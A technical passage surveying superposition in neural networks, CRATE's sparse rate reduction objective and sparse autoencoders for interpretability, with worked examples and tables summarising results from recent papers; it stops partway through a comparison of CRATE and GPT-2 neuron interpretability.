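If fur and whiskers always occur together and equally strongly, a model can represent both with the same vector, of length 0.71. The reading for fur is then half the strength of fur plus half the strength of whiskers, which equals the strength of fur. Half of the reading comes from the overlap between the two features, so one dimension can represent both without a ReLU. But if fur occurred alone, the readings for fur and whiskers would each be half the strength of fur.

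To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial features with 10,000 common words. Each input recorded which words occurred in a passage from the WikiText-103 collection. They trained Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay on a circle. "Christmas" was on December's side, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

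Weight decay favors projecting the data onto their $d$ main directions over filtering out interference with a ReLU, because the projection has a smaller sum of squared weights. Filtering requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about $N$, compared with only $d$ for the projection.

A smaller experiment used twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features on a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. So the geometry of a representation depends on the layer's width as well as the data.

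These results suggest that a representation with superposition can still meet several of Ma's criteria for a good one. If the data lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, a layer with $d$ neurons can be compressed, linear and perfectly invertible even though the directions of 10,000 words overlap heavily. The layer fails only on incoherence and axis alignment, and only if the words count as the features.

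### The conflict as an argument

The objection to the goal of Yu and colleagues goes like this:

1. The goal requires features to have orthogonal directions along the neuron axes.
2. A layer with $d$ neurons has room for at most $d$ orthogonal directions.
3. Trained networks represent more than $d$ features.
4. Trained networks therefore miss the goal.

The second step is a theorem, since orthogonal directions are linearly independent. The optimum theorem for rate reduction includes the same limit as a condition. The argument is valid, so the dispute is about whether the first and third steps are true.

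People sometimes draw the stronger conclusion that the goal itself is a mistake, because a network that met it would have to drop useful features. This follows only if dropping those features does more harm than interference would. The toy models support that premise for rare features in a layer of fixed width.

The first premise assumes a stronger goal than the one Yu and colleagues stated. They ask for incoherence between the low-dimensional subspaces for "different parts of the data distribution". A layer with 768 neurons has room for twelve orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions each. If every subspace contained 200 overlapping feature directions, the layer would represent 2,400 features and the subspaces would still be orthogonal. Each subspace could even occupy its own block of 64 neurons. However, representations within each block would be less sparse, and we could no longer expect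 each neuron to represent one feature.

Sparse rate reduction measures the tokens of one input at a time and then averages over inputs, and a single photograph contains only a small fraction of all features. In a similar case, Elhage and colleagues studied a network with ten dimensions and two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were always active together. Each set formed a nearly orthogonal basis, but directions from different sets overlapped. A network could therefore look free of superposition on any one kind of input. Elhage and colleagues don't consider this enough to support claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

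### How many features are there?

The third premise is harder to check because nobody has a list of a language model's features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. But a model can represent many things without giving each its own direction, since twenty independent yes-or-no features, each on its own axis, can distinguish more than a million kinds of thing.

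The smallest GPT-2 has an output vector for each of about 50,000 tokens, in 768 dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, this part of the network has more features than dimensions. Liu and others (2025) measured how the loss of several language models falls with width and fitted an exponent of $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the value of 1 that their theory of superposition predicts. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the study's geometric measurements covered only the output layer and that the fit does not establish the cause.

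Gurnee and others (2023) studied the layers in between and found that early neurons in the Pythia language models respond to many unrelated word combinations. In one case, the sum of three neurons' activations identified a compound word almost perfectly. This looks like superposition, but they did not try to show that there were more features than neurons. The size of a sparse autoencoder does not show how many features a model has either, because the researcher chooses that size.

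Bereska and colleagues propose a way to count. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each atom's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{d}.$$

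Four atoms with equal shares give $F = 4$, so $\psi$ is 1.33 in a layer with three neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret values above 1 as superposition. In toy models, the measure correlated with the known degree of superposition at 0.94. It stayed at or below 1 in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, and in Pythia-70M it peaked in the early feedforward blocks.

The measure can miss superposition when shares are unequal. If one of the four atoms has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, $F$ falls to 2.56 and $\psi$ to 0.85, which indicates no superposition, although four directions still can't be orthogonal in three dimensions. The error can be large for realistic frequencies. Suppose 10,000 features have shares proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, roughly as word frequencies do. Then $F$ is about 740, and in a layer with 768 neurons $\psi$ is 0.96. The measure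 seems better suited to tracking how evenly a network uses its features than to testing the third premise.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* proposes a stricter measure, the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that a given class of decoders can recover to a given accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. If the decoder must recover more than half of the variance, the packing degree for two rare features in one dimension is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one. But calculating it requires knowing the features first. The third premise is therefore plausible for language models, and hard to deny for their output vectors, but nobody has measured it directly in the middle layers.

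### One subspace or many features

In the model behind CRATE, a single token lies on one subspace, whereas under the superposition hypothesis it is a sum of several features.

The difference affects what counts as noise. Suppose one neuron represents animals and another represents places, and a token $(1.2, 1)$ contains both features. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the denoising formula of Yu and colleagues gives the two subspaces weights of 0.92 and 0.08 and returns about $(1.10, 0.08)$. This removes most of the place component, because under the one-subspace model a second large component is most likely noise.

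A CRATE layer adds the outputs of its heads, so a token can keep components in several subspaces. The architecture therefore accommodates combined features better than the model that motivated it.

### Lines in a plane

A simple test of how the objective responds to too many features uses $K$ evenly spaced lines in a plane, with the same number of unit tokens on each and $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$ as before. Each line represents one feature, and at most two can be mutually orthogonal.

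With two or more lines, the tokens spread equally in all directions, so the coding rate of all tokens together is $R = \tfrac12\ln(3 \times 3) \approx 1.099$ nats per token. If the groups are known, the rate within each line is $\tfrac12\ln 5 \approx 0.805$ nats per token, and the difference is 0.294 nats regardless of the number of lines. CRATE's version projects all tokens onto all lines. The average squared projection is one half, so each line adds $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.347$ nats to $R^c$, and the rate reduction with $K$ lines is $1.099 - 0.347K$.

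| Number of lines | Rate reduction with known groups | Rate reduction in CRATE's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.294 | −0.288 |

When the groups are known, superposition does not lower the objective. The value 0.294 is the highest that unit vectors in a plane can reach at this $\epsilon$, whatever the grouping. Extra features do not raise the objective either. If four groups share two orthogonal lines, two to a line, the value is still 0.294, even though no decoder could tell apart the two groups on the same line. This version of the objective therefore gives the same value to superposing features and to merging them.

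CRATE's version penalises each additional subspace heavily. With three subspaces, giving up features even scores higher than keeping them all. Putting all tokens on one line and turning the other two subspaces perpendicular to it gives 0.255, more than four times the value for three evenly spread lines.

This case for a conflict assumes one subspace per feature, but in CRATE the number of subspaces is the number of attention heads, which the designer fixes in advance. Suppose there are two subspaces, along the two neuron axes, and the tokens lie on evenly spread lines. The rate reduction is 0.405 whether there are three, four or a hundred lines, because both of its terms depend on the tokens only through $ZZ^\top$. It also doesn't depend on whether a token contains one feature or two. Tokens at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the same value as tokens at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which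 combine both axes.

The $\ell^1$ penalty, however, averages 1 per token when all tokens lie on the axes and at least 1.24 when they lie on three evenly spread lines. So with a fixed number of heads, the penalty is the only part of sparse rate reduction that discourages superposition in this example.

### How much "approximately" can help

Soon after CRATE appeared, one suggestion for resolving this conflict was to require features to be only approximately orthogonal and only approximately aligned with the neurons. Relaxing orthogonality works well, since in 768 dimensions a hundred million random directions would probably all have pairwise cosines below 0.3.

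These directions are far from the neuron axes. The largest cosine between a random direction and any axis is typically about 0.12. If nearly orthogonal features must also be close to an axis, there can again be at most $d$ of them. Two directions that each have a cosine above 0.9 with the same axis are within 26 degrees of it, and so within 52 degrees of each other. Their cosine is then above $2 \times 0.9^2 - 1 = 0.62$, so nearly orthogonal features cannot share an axis.

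Opposite pairs get around this limit, with one feature on the positive half of an axis and another on the negative half. But this is impossible in a layer whose activations can't be negative, such as the output of CRATE's sparsifying step.

A weaker kind of alignment leaves much more room. Elhage and colleagues call a representation partially basis-aligned if each feature direction has only a few nonzero entries. Suppose each feature uses $s$ of the 768 neurons with equal positive weights, and any two features share at most one neuron. Their cosine is then at most $1/s$. The 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs. Each feature uses up $s(s-1)/2$ of these pairs, and no two features can use the same one, which limits the number of features:

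| Neurons per feature | Largest cosine | Most features possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 768 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 294,528 |
| 4 | 0.25 | about 49,000 |
| 8 | 0.125 | about 10,500 |
| 16 | 0.063 | about 2,450 |

A simple construction comes fairly close to the limit for eight neurons per feature. It splits 712 of the neurons into eight groups of 89, numbering the groups from 0 to 7 and the neurons in each group from 0 to 88. Each feature has its own pair of numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 88, and uses neuron $aj + b$ modulo 89 in group $j$. Because 89 is prime, two different features share at most one neuron. This gives $89^2 = 7{,}921$ features, more than ten for every neuron in the layer.

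Training can produce codes of this general kind. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network computed the ReLU for half of the features and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features.

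A layer could also represent common and rare features differently. Half of the 768 neurons could represent 384 common features exactly, one each. The same construction with groups of 47 would fit 2,209 rare features into the other half. This is consistent with the guess that common features would get the cleanest directions. In the toy models, the most important features also keep their own dimensions longest as sparsity increases.

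Partial alignment has drawbacks, though. A feature of strength 1 that is spread over eight neurons has an $\ell^1$ norm of 2.83 instead of 1, so the penalty in sparse rate reduction discourages it. The number of active features also has to stay small. Summing a feature's eight neurons with equal weights gives 1 when only that feature is active, but it also gives 1 when the feature is absent and eight others are active, each sharing a different one of those neurons. With at most seven active features of strength 1, a threshold can always separate the two cases. Each neuron may also belong to as many as 109 features, so a researcher would have to look at groups of neurons to tell which feature is active.

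## Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, neither inspecting single neurons nor rotating the activations can separate them all. Interpretability researchers instead use dictionary learning, which looks for a set of vectors, called atoms, such that each activation vector is a weighted sum of only a few of them.

### Learning a dictionary from data

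Sparse coding takes the dictionary as given and looks for the few atoms that make up a vector. Dictionary learning has to find the atoms as well. Given activation vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$, one common version looks for a matrix of atoms $D$ and a list of strengths $a_i$ for each vector that together minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac12\lVert z_i - Da_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\right).$$

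Every atom must have length 1, because otherwise one could lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the strengths smaller. Olshausen and Field minimised a function of this kind in their 1996 study of natural images. They alternated between finding the strengths for the current dictionary and changing the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error. The atoms became small edges at different positions and angles.

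The data cannot determine the order of the atoms or their signs, but they may determine everything else. If only one atom is active at a time, every activation vector lies on one of $N$ lines, and the atoms are the directions of those lines. If two are active at a time, the vectors lie on planes, and the atoms are among the lines where the planes meet.

The earlier example had red, wheels and fur along the three neuron axes and printed text along $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. Each pair of these four features spans a plane, giving six planes in total. Three planes meet along each feature direction, but only two meet along any other line of intersection, such as the one through $(1,1,0)$. Someone with enough data to identify the planes could therefore pick out the four features, even though some individual activation vectors would still be ambiguous.

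In 2006 Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein used this kind of reasoning to prove a general condition for a dictionary to be unique. If each vector combines $k$ atoms and $k$ is less than half the spark, it is enough for the data to include at least $k+1$ vectors in general position for every combination of $k$ atoms. With 3,072 atoms and $k=3$, this takes about 19 billion vectors. Complete dictionaries, like the one in CRATE, need far fewer. Spielman, Wang and Wright showed in 2012 that about $d\log d$ random sparse vectors are enough, which is a few thousand for 768 neurons if we ignore constants.

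These results assume exactly sparse data, and a unique answer is no guarantee that training will find it.

### The sparse autoencoder

Solving a separate optimisation problem for each of several hundred million activation vectors would take too long. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a single layer, the encoder, which computes all the strengths at once. A second layer, the decoder, adds up the atoms:

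$$a = \sigma\left(E(z - c) + b\right), \qquad \hat z = Da + c.$$

Here $E$ is the encoder matrix, $b$ and $c$ are learned biases, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts all of these to make $\hat z$ close to $z$. As an example of the scale, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text.

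Good reconstruction alone is easy to achieve. If the dictionary contains an atom for each direction of each neuron axis, a ReLU encoder can rebuild every activation vector perfectly from the original neurons. The pressure towards meaningful atoms has to come from sparsity, and the main designs differ in how they enforce it:

- ReLU SAEs add the penalty $\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$ to the loss. This also shrinks the strengths of the atoms that should be active.
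- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more atoms than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs set a strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leave it unchanged.
- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from only the first few atoms, and again from larger initial groups. This tends to put general features first.

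### One step of the same algorithm

CRATE's sparsifying step comes from ISTA, and so, in effect, does the SAE encoder. Starting from a code of zero, one ISTA step gives

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\eta D^\top z - \eta\lambda\mathbf{1}\right).$$

This is a ReLU encoder with $E = \eta D^\top$, $b = -\eta\lambda\mathbf{1}$ and $c = 0$. Its weights are tied, so the encoder detects each atom by projecting the input onto the atom itself. CRATE-α's sparsifying block starts with this step, and its second dictionary acts as a decoder.

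The two approaches use the same algorithm in different places. In CRATE-α, later layers depend on the result, and training shapes the dictionary to help with the network's task. An SAE is separate from the finished network, and its dictionary only has to reproduce the network's activations. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) present this difference as the motivation for their CRATE language model.

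One step gives only a rough sparse code when atoms overlap. Suppose two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the activation is exactly the first atom. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, one step gives strengths of 0.45 and 0.20, so the second atom appears to be active too. Repeating the step eventually gives 0.9 and 0, because as the first atom's strength grows, it accounts for the part of the activation that was initially assigned to the second.

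An SAE can reduce this error without more steps by learning an encoder that differs from the decoder. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the more an atom overlaps with another, the less its encoder direction resembles its decoder direction. A training recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread starts with $E = D^\top$ and lets the two diverge during training. According to *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), the encoder in trained SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 is still close to the decoder's transpose under an inner product based on $(DD^\top)^{-1}$, which resembles the whitening of Park and colleagues.

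### Criterion by criterion

| Criterion | CRATE | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Complete; overcomplete inside the blocks of CRATE-α | Overcomplete, often with 16 to 64 atoms per neuron |
| Incoherence | Assumed in the derivation, not enforced in training | Usually assumed, sometimes added as a penalty |
| Sparsity | Few active neurons | Few active atoms |
| Basic unit | Subspaces in attention, single directions in the sparsifying step | Single directions, or small groups in some recent designs |
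| What it describes | The activations the network itself uses | An approximation to another network's activations |
| Decoding | Back to the input, with a separate decoder | Back to the activation, with its own decoder |

The two are closest on incoherence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) states the usual assumptions behind SAEs as a definition: there are many more directions than dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions is at most some small $\varepsilon$, and few directions are active at once. Yu and colleagues assume something similar about subspaces. In both cases, whether the assumption holds after standard training depends on chance or on the data.

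The largest practical difference between SAEs and CRATE is that SAEs have approximation error. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports that a standard SAE for GPT-2 explained 99.1% of the variance with 60 active atoms, and one for Mistral-7B explained 96.7% with 285. The unexplained variance may still matter, since a feature can affect the model's computation without contributing much variance. CRATE has no such error because its sparse code is part of the computation.

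### Tests with known features

To check whether SAEs find the true features, researchers test them on artificial activations that they build from known directions. The results vary enormously.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can fail even on ideal data. It simplifies the loss by treating features as if they appeared one at a time. Some solutions then have zero loss even though none of their atoms matches a true feature. Training can also stop at a bad solution. For example, an SAE trained on two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, may have two atoms but use only one. That atom fires for both features, and the decoder returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ each time. The total squared error is 1, but no slight change to only the encoder or only the decoder reduces it.

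Tang and colleagues prove that such points, called partial minima, exist for every grouping of features that an encoder can produce, if at least one atom responds to several features. A partial minimum need not be a true local minimum, because changing both matrices together may still lower the loss. Training might therefore stall in many places, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it does. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting atoms that never fired lowered the final loss, which suggests that stalling does happen.

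*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs with tied weights and no $\ell^1$ penalty. It shows that if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the transpose of the true dictionary is an optimal encoder. But even this encoder recovers every feature's strength only when features are so rare that they almost never occur together.

In one example, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third point in opposite directions. The activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$, and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it understates the strongest feature and misses the third. The SAE can't recover the original strengths from the activation alone, because the activation would be identical if the second feature had a strength of 0.2 and the third were absent.

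Their second example is stronger evidence against the encoder. Three features point 120 degrees apart, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from all three leaves the activation unchanged, so the sparsest explanation is 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A full sparse coding algorithm with a small sparsity penalty would come close to this, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in the more polysemantic dimensions, and report that this makes the atoms more interpretable.

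How many feature directions do trained SAEs find? Two groups measured this with similar designs but very different data:

| Test | Features and dimensions | Average number active | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 in 768 | about 10 | TopK 85%, BatchTopK 85%, ReLU 0% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | TopK 99.9%, BatchTopK 0.1% |
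| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | TopK 43%, three other designs 7–9% |

The 0% for ReLU SAEs depends on a strict threshold, a cosine of at least 0.95, but their average best match was only 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions. The test also falls outside the range of Tang and colleagues' theorem, which requires each of the 1,000 features to be present at most 0.1% of the time. In this test, ten features were active on average, so the average feature was present 1% of the time.

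BatchTopK fell from 85% to almost nothing between the two tests, so neither result can be taken as a property of the design. Korznikov and colleagues' test is very demanding. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the formula $k\log(N/k)$ gives about 101 dimensions, and their activations had 100. Recovering the features' strengths would be difficult even with the true dictionary. Their more important finding is that reconstruction quality did not show how many features had been recovered. When the features had unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, whether they had recovered 43% of the features or 7%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

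SynthSAEBench is closer to a real model. Most of its 16,384 features belong to trees, and 34 are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 200 million samples and scored each atom as a detector for the feature it matched best. The score was F1, which combines the share of an atom's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

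The information was therefore available to a linear readout, but the SAEs did not fully use it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, because every feature in the benchmark is a direction. However, they deliberately made the task harder by giving the SAEs a quarter as many atoms as there were features, arguing that SAEs also have too few atoms in real language models. A dictionary that is too small can reduce its error by mixing several features in one atom.

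### Absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a general atom with more specific ones. For example, an atom for mathematics may split into one for algebra and one for geometry. Anthropic researchers described this feature splitting in 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. This splitting can be useful because researchers can choose how detailed a description they want.

*A is for Absorption* describes a more harmful version. An atom seems to represent a general feature, such as words starting with E, but fails to fire on some of those words, such as "elephant", because the atom for "elephant" has absorbed the first-letter information. As a detector, the general atom would work well on most examples but fail on a few for no visible reason.

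The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have orthogonal directions, and the second is active only when the first is. An SAE with one atom for each represents a golden retriever with two active atoms of strength 1, so the $\ell^1$ norm is 2. If the SAE replaces the second atom with the normalised sum of both directions, it can reconstruct a golden retriever perfectly with that atom alone, at strength 1.41. The "dog" atom must then be inactive for golden retrievers, or it would add "dog" twice. Both the number of active atoms and the $\ell^1$ norm fall, but the description is worse because the "dog" atom no longer fires for every dog.

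Many features in language imply other features, so absorption is hard to avoid. Dalili and Mahdavi compared several designs on GPT-2 using a standard first-letter test. Average absorption was 55% for JumpReLU, 27% for ReLU, 19% for BatchTopK and 11% for TopK.

### Penalising overlap

In this example the combined atom has a cosine of 0.71 with "dog", whereas the true directions are orthogonal. This suggests a remedy, which is to penalise atoms that overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add the following term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

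$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_{j \neq i} d_i^\top d_j\right)^2.$$

It penalises each atom's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour. To save computation, it divides the atoms at random into groups of 8,192 at each step and looks for neighbours only within each group.

They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 atoms, 70 of them active at a time. Compared with traditional SAEs, absorption fell by 65%, and the rate at which separate features such as "red" and "square" merged into one atom fell by 15%. Reconstruction was slightly worse. The average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than for BatchTopK, close to the value for random directions. Because one could get such low cosines without any training, the drop in absorption is better evidence for the method.

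Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, also adapt the language model to the dictionary. They train an SAE with a penalty on the squared cosines between all pairs of atoms, insert it into Gemma 2 2B so that everything passes through it, and fine-tune the rest of the model while keeping the atoms fixed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly with the strength of the penalty. In one example, they swapped the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman but still solved the problem correctly. They report that such interventions affect other features less when the penalty is stronger.

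The penalty works well if the true features are nearly orthogonal, but distorts them if they are not. Suppose two breeds of dog have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The closest pair of orthogonal atoms lies symmetrically around them, with each atom 18 degrees from its breed's direction. A dog of the first breed at strength 1 then activates its own atom at 0.95 and the other breed's atom at 0.32. The dictionary is now incoherent, as intended, but it represents every dog of either breed as a mixture of both.

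There are reasons to expect features to overlap. Prieto and colleagues found that networks place correlated features close together because the overlap helps reconstruction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* draws on earlier work in which general and specific concepts had orthogonal directions, but concepts at the same level, such as different dog breeds, could overlap. It calls this pattern conditional orthogonality. Penalising overlap between all features therefore suits "dog" and "golden retriever", but it also pushes two breeds apart even though their directions can overlap. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) compromises by penalising overlap only between top-level features.

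*From Flat to Hierarchical* instead changes the encoder. Its matching pursuit SAE selects the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what is left. Because each new atom has to fit something that the last one did not, the atoms for a given input tend to be orthogonal without a global penalty. In the paper's tests on small artificial trees, this SAE preserved the hierarchy better than others did. On the much larger SynthSAEBench, however, it had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition, its reconstruction improved while its atoms got worse. A more powerful encoder can evidently use accidental overlaps between atoms to lower the error.

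### Does splitting stop?

*Striking Implications for Learning Theory, Interpretability — and Safety?*, a LessWrong post on CRATE, suggested that feature splitting might occur because a cluster of similar atoms covers one subspace. In that case, the splitting of that subspace "should limit at its dimension", so a plane, for instance, would split into only two atoms.

Dalili and Mahdavi's theory shows when this is true. They consider a feature whose vectors fill a sphere of radius $t$ in a subspace of dimension $p$. If the decoder can use $p$ atoms at once, then $p$ atoms are enough for perfect reconstruction, as the post expected. If it can use only $k < p$ of them at once, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

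$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(p-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle of radius 1 and an error of at most 0.1, one atom at a time means 16 atoms, or 32 if strengths cannot be negative.

An SAE is usually free to use two atoms for a circle, but the $\ell^1$ penalty discourages it. If the atoms are evenly spaced and strengths are nonnegative, the average $\ell^1$ norm needed to reproduce a point on the circle exactly is:

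| Number of atoms | Average $\ell^1$ norm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 1.003 |

Four atoms, one in each direction along two axes, are enough to reconstruct every point in a plane. Adding more atoms lowers the penalty further, but by less each time. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a subspace of any dimension $p \geq 2$, an orthonormal basis does not minimise the loss if the SAE has spare atoms and $\lambda$ is small. They argue less formally that splitting continues until there are roughly $(t/\lambda)^{p-1}$ atoms. With $t = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 10 atoms for a plane and 1,000 for a four-dimensional subspace.

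The proof covers one feature at a time and the $\ell^1$ penalty, but other designs also favor splitting. If a TopK SAE activates one atom instead of two for a point on a circle, it can use the other for a different feature. When Dalili and Mahdavi fitted dictionaries of 256 atoms to a circle, a sphere and a helix, all five standard designs spread the shapes over tens to hundreds of atoms. So the conjecture fails for ordinary SAEs. Splitting can still end early if the data are not continuous. For example, Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, but Gupta and colleagues found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the activations form seven clusters with little between them. Seven atoms might be enough for these clusters, which is still more than the two dimensions of the circle's plane.

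Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, makes subspaces the basic unit, which brings SAEs closer to Yu and colleagues' picture. It divides the dictionary into small groups of atoms and keeps the groups with the largest activation, without penalizing individual strengths inside a group. A separate penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than necessary. They prove that, for a single feature, the best solution puts the whole subspace in one group. The atoms inside the group are determined only up to rotation, as with rate reduction.

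On GPT-2, average absorption was 4.6% for SASA and 11.4% for TopK, the best of the standard designs trained on the same data. Scores for how well a language model could explain the atoms were almost identical, at 0.833 and 0.831. On Mistral-7B, the difference in absorption was smaller, with 18.3% for SASA and 24.0% for a standard SAE that another group had trained on twice as many tokens.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

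If SAEs found the true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the atoms of such pairs and found two distinct groups, atoms with a close counterpart in the other SAE and "orphans" with none. Many orphans were easy to interpret, so a single training run probably misses a good number of meaningful features.

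The average cosine between matched atoms means little without a random baseline. Liu calculated this baseline in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* and compared it with the agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. For a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when the dictionaries still agreed no better than random ones. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the random value.

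On one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement was 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value for every dictionary size Liu tried. In 1,024 dimensions, the best match among a few thousand random directions has a cosine of about 0.11, so the average cosine between matched atoms in the trained dictionaries was probably around 0.5. The higher ratio therefore does not mean closer agreement. That average could come from a mixture of nearly identical atoms and atoms with no close match.

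True features could exist even if SAEs disagree, because each SAE could recover a different part of a long list. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* predicts that larger SAEs should then recover a growing set of stable features, and reports that they did so on two large embedding models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) questions whether any SAE gives a unique and complete list. Both papers can be right if only some of the atoms in any one dictionary are stable features.

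### How useful are they?

Most of the 2025 results critical of SAEs concern tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. Kantamneni and others found that SAEs do worse than logistic regression at detecting known concepts in activations, which fits the probes' advantage on SynthSAEBench. There is little reason to expect an unsupervised method to find a better direction for a concept than a method trained on labelled examples of it. Wu and others, and Smith and others, also reported disappointing results on practical tasks.

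The 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues raises doubts about the favourable scores too. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting some parts to random values. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Their main comparison gave the following scores:

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
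| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few atoms | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An atom that only has to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction is not really random, because it can rotate by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction orthogonal to the start. But Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with completely fixed random atoms, or with fixed random encoders, did surprisingly well. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The tests may still measure something useful, because a roughly correct direction can be good enough for a particular edit.

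*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that critics have been testing SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labels, so it can only find concepts that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE can suggest new ones for researchers to test by other means. Duplicate and missing features matter less for this purpose than they would for a safety monitor. For example, Gujral and others (2025) used SAEs to find biologically interpretable features in protein language models, where researchers can compare an atom's activity with what they know about the proteins.

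## Building the structure in compared with extracting it afterwards

CRATE avoids the approximation error of SAEs because its sparse code is part of the computation. But extraction works on models that people already use and doesn't affect their performance. Building the structure in requires training a new model, and few people will want it unless it performs nearly as well as existing ones.

### CRATE against GPT-2

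Bai and Ma trained CRATE language models with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers on the Pile, a large collection of text, and compared them with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. As in CRATE-α, each layer computes a code with four times as many entries as the token vector (such as 3,072 for 768 dimensions). But this version does not add the decoded result to the old tokens, so the next layer receives only what the code contains. Bai and Ma treated the entries of this code as CRATE's neurons and tried to interpret them, along with the hidden neurons of GPT-2's feedforward blocks.

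Two language models score the neurons automatically. Mistral-7B reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of them. LLaMA-2-7B then predicts the activations from the explanation and the text alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100.

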